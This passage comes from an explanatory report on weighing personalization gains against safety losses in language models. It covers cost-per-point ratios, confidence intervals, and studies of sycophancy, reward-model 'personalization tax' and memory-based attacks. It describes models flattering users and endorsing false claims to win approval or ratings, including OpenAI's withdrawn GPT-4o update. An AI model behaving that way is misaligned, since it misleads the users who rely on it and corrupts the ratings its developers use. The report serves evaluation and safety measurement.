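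## How an overstated gain makes a safety cost look small

Adapting a model to its users can lower its score on safety tests, such as those that check how often it refuses dangerous requests or corrects false claims. Readers who see a ten-point gain with users and a four-point loss on safety will weigh one against the other. If the gain is overstated, the trade will look better than it is.

### The cost per point of gain

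The comparison that readers make, often without writing it down, is a ratio:

cost per point = (safety(baseline) − safety(adapted)) / (S(adapted) − S(baseline))

In the invented example from the first section, the adapted model scored ten points above its baseline, but only three of those points were specific to the user. Suppose adaptation also lowered the model's safety score by four points. The ratio of safety lost to personalization gained is 4/10 = 0.4 for the whole gain and 4/3 ≈ 1.33 for the user-specific part. A developer who will give up at most one point of safety per point of personalization would release the model based on the first ratio but not the second.

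The other seven points should not count toward justifying the risks of personalization, because the developer could have achieved them without adapting the model to any one user, for example by training it on everyone's pooled preferences.

However, the figure of 1.33 is correct only if those seven general points involve no loss of safety. To check this, the developer has to split the safety loss in the same way as the gain. If the model loses two of the four safety points even with a stranger's profile, only the other two are specific to the user, and the ratio is 2/3 = 0.67. Dividing the full loss by only the user-specific gain would make the safety loss from personalization look twice as large as it is.

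In practice, a safety loss can be specific to the user or come from adaptation in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular synthetic user. They counted inappropriate agreement, or endorsing a claim that the model should have corrected or questioned. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised the rate by 7.0 percentage points on average across 14 models, while another user's profile hardly changed it, so nearly all of this harm was specific to the user. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the model tuned on pooled ratings also became more sycophantic, so some of the harm came from tuning in general.

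### Why the ratio breaks down near zero

Dividing the safety loss by a small, uncertain gain gives an even more uncertain ratio. The table assumes a safety loss of exactly four points and a standard error of 1.1 points for the gain, as in the earlier example of a test with 170 users.

| Measured gain | 95% interval for the gain | Cost per point | Range of the cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 to 12.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.51 |
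| 3 | 0.8 to 5.2 | 1.33 | 0.8 to 4.7 |
| 1 | −1.2 to 3.2 | 4.00 | above 1.3 or below −3.5 |

In the last row, the gain could be zero, so the safety loss per point of gain could be arbitrarily large. The gain could also be negative, which would mean that adaptation made the model worse for users as well as less safe. The real ranges are wider because the safety loss has its own error.

A negative ratio of safety loss to gain with users is also ambiguous. A model that gains five points with users and becomes two points safer has a ratio of −0.4, and so does a model that loses five points with users and two points of safety.

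Adaptation sometimes improves safety scores. In *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of safety for students, each of six models had a higher average safety score when given a student's profile. Tang and colleagues found that models adapted to famous people did better on safety and factuality but worse on reasoning. They think the improvements came from GPT-4, which had labeled the training data.

Developers should report the gain and the safety loss separately, each with its own interval. Readers can then decide how much each is worth, since a point of win rate and a point on a refusal test have no common unit. The ratio of loss to gain can also change with how ties are counted. The GPT-4 comparisons in *Personalized Soups* gave a gain of 7.1 or 9.9 points, depending on the tie rule, so a four-point safety loss would be 0.56 or 0.40 points for each point gained.

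### Safety losses in per-user reward models

Dong and colleagues measured both quantities for reward models. They started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. They then tested the tuned models on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. For P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, the tuned models predicted users' choices much better, but their safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%, a decline the researchers call a "personalization tax". For TL;DR, neither the predictions nor the safety and reasoning scores changed much.

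The choice of baseline also affects how large the safety loss looks beside the gain. On Personal-LLM, separate models for each user gained 24 points over an existing reward model but 12 over a pooled one. If the safety loss on that dataset were the full 20 points, each point gained would come with a safety loss of 0.83 points against the existing model and 1.67 against the pooled one. But the paper measures the safety loss relative to the reward model before tuning, so the loss may include damage that any further training would cause. In that case, 1.67 is too high.

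The TL;DR result fits the idea that adaptation does little harm where users mostly agree, because adapting to their preferences changes the model less. Three datasets are too few to establish this, and TL;DR also differs from the other two in having human annotators and a single narrow task.

These results also can't show how safe a chatbot would be. A reward model that ranks a harmful response above a refusal does no damage if the language model never writes the harmful response. But if a developer trains a language model heavily on a faulty reward, the model may learn to write responses worse than any in the test. The loss in a deployed system could therefore be smaller or larger than the 20%.

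Tests of models that write text do find losses of safety. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) gave conversational agents harmless memories of their users. In most categories of harmful request, attacks succeeded more often than they did against the same models without memory. The increase was smallest for a system that stores abstract memories and large for two that store detailed episodes. The loss of safety therefore depends on how a system stores what it knows about the user, and a developer can compare designs on both gain and safety.

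The safety cost also depends on the model and on how far the profile is from the user's message. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Putting a long technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's average effect from 7.0 points to 3.9.

The safety loss from fine-tuning also depends on how long the model is trained. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data and then less common. By the end, two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A developer should therefore measure the gain and the safety loss on the same saved version of the model.

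### When flattery counts as a gain

If users or judges reward agreement, a model can score higher by endorsing a user's false claim. The developer then counts a safety failure as a benefit, and a safety test that covers only dangerous requests will not detect it. Suppose that two of the three user-specific points in the invented example come from endorsing the user's mistakes. Only one useful point remains, so the ratio of safety loss to useful gain rises from 1.33 to 4. Adding the harm from those endorsements to the safety loss would raise it further.

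The swapped-profile test does not remove gains that come from flattery. A model that endorses Ana's mistaken ideas about nutrition because her profile mentions them will probably stop when it receives Ben's profile instead. The flattery then counts as user-specific, which is usually a sign of real personalization.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. These measurements showed a clear gain and, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, no safety cost. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior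 was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days later.

Although the update included changes to memory, it was not mainly an attempt to personalize the model. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

How much people reward agreement varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Personalized reward models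 often use data from Chatbot Arena, so they could learn to reward agreement with such claims.

LLM judges can pick up the same preference from their instructions. When the researchers had Claude Opus write a rubric for "supportiveness", the rubric rewarded responses that validate the user's views and penalized those that challenge them. They trained a small model on rubrics for 20 such values and on rubrics for their opposites. Inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The researchers had chosen these values because the values seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

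Users' ratings can also miss a loss of accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one model under different instructions on factual questions while a simulated user pushed wrong answers. The model's final answers were correct 81.9% of the time when it was told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when it was told to be strongly sycophantic. In separate conversations about policy, participants rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the version without special instructions.

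A developer who relied on satisfaction would therefore choose the less accurate model. But the instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked the more accurate model only for its bluntness. The sycophantic versions also received no higher ratings than the one without special instructions, so more flattery doesn't always produce a larger gain.

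Even without flattery, accuracy has a small effect on people's choices. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an average Arena user picks a response with a perfect accuracy score over an otherwise similar one scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. Adding a table to a response gives it a 54% chance of beating an otherwise identical one. On the log-odds scale, the table offsets more than half of the effect of the lower accuracy score. In their model, 16% of users give accuracy no weight, although the data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate responses.

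### Gain and harm in the same experiment

Two studies of sycophancy measured both what people like and what harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher, but the sycophantic model made them less willing to repair conflicts with other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants chose a sycophantic model over neutral and challenging ones. But people who had used the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who had used a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). Both studies are about sycophancy in general, so they show that people can favor sycophantic models despite these harms, but not how much sycophancy personalization adds.

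*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measures how personalization affects two qualities. Affective alignment is emotional support and a deferential tone, and epistemic independence is a model's willingness to question the user's views and keep its own. Nine models answered with and without a randomly chosen user profile, and an LLM judge compared the two responses. The table shows how often the judge found more of each quality in the personalized response, so 50% means no difference.

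| Quality | Personal advice | Moral disputes in which the user was at fault | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% | – |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% | – |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% | – |
| Openness to the user's opinion | – | – | 70.4% |

Personalization made models more supportive in both settings where the researchers measured support, but its effect on independence depended on the task. It made them question the user's framing more often when giving advice but give in more readily in debates. On factual questions, user profiles did not systematically make sycophancy worse. A developer who tested only advice would find a safety benefit, one who tested only debates would find a safety cost, and averaging the two results could hide both.

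In a ten-round debate between two copies of one model, a profile alone didn't significantly increase how often the defending model abandoned its position, but rebuttals that drew on the invented user's personal experience did. Testing only single responses can therefore miss a loss that appears in longer conversations.

No users rated the responses, so the study can't show how large a gain the extra validation would produce. The profiles were also invented and unrelated to the people who asked the questions. A model that questions someone's framing because of traits they don't have is more independent but not necessarily more helpful.

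In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with and without profiles and retrieved memories. Profiles made the models more sycophantic, lowered their accuracy on standard questions by up to 4.3%, and led them to leave out options that would have been useful to the person. The researchers also had annotators, rather than the users themselves, rate usefulness. These ratings did not change in proportion to the harms, so they are a poor substitute for measuring the harms directly.

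### When personalization looks too expensive

The measured safety cost can also be too high. One of the sycophancy scores Wang and colleagues use reflects how far a response moves toward the user's preferences, compared with a general response. Some of that movement is harmful bias, but following a legitimate preference moves a response in the same direction. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of responses switched sides, as they should if the preference is a matter of taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly avoid this problem by labeling whether each claim deserves agreement.

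The measured gain can also be too low. Inconsistent choices can make a true gain of five points look like three, as in the last section's example. If the safety loss is four points, the loss per point of gain then appears to be 1.33 when it is really 0.8. The measured safety loss doesn't shrink in the same way when the tests have fixed correct answers, so the errors don't cancel out.

A strong baseline can have a similar effect, because a pooled model already provides some personalization. When a task like TL;DR leaves little to gain, even a tiny safety loss makes the ratio of safety loss to gain very high. That is a good reason not to personalize for that task, but it doesn't justify rejecting personalization on tasks where users disagree more.

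Rejecting personalization because of such errors deprives users of a real benefit. It also leaves them with a less safe model if profiles improve safety, as they did for the students in *CASTLE*.

### What a report of a gain should state

Readers need the following information to judge whether a gain is worth its safety cost:

- **The gain over each baseline.** The report should compare the adapted model with the unmodified model and with one tuned on pooled data, and give the result with another user's profile.
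- **The safety loss for the same comparisons.** Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of the loss is specific to personalization.
- **Uncertainty.** Each gain and loss needs a confidence interval and the number of users behind it. A ratio is useful only if the interval for the gain is well above zero.
- **Who judged the responses.** The report should state whether the users themselves chose, how it counts ties, and whether the model that scored the responses also helped to select or train them. Retest agreement shows how much inconsistent choices may have hidden.
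- **The conditions of the safety test.** The profile or memory should be present, as it will be in use. When Tang and colleagues removed the profile from their tuned model, its safety and reasoning scores returned close to the baseline, so a test without the profile could miss the effect entirely.
- **Inappropriate agreement.** The test should include false claims that fit the user's profile, because a mismatched profile may reveal almost no harm.
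- **Results by task and by user.** Advice and debate can have opposite effects, and the people who gain most may not be the ones who bear the safety cost.
- **A control group for studies over time.** In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, repeated use changed how useful and close to them people found the model more than personalization did. A developer who only compared ratings before and after adding memory could mistake that change for a personalization gain.
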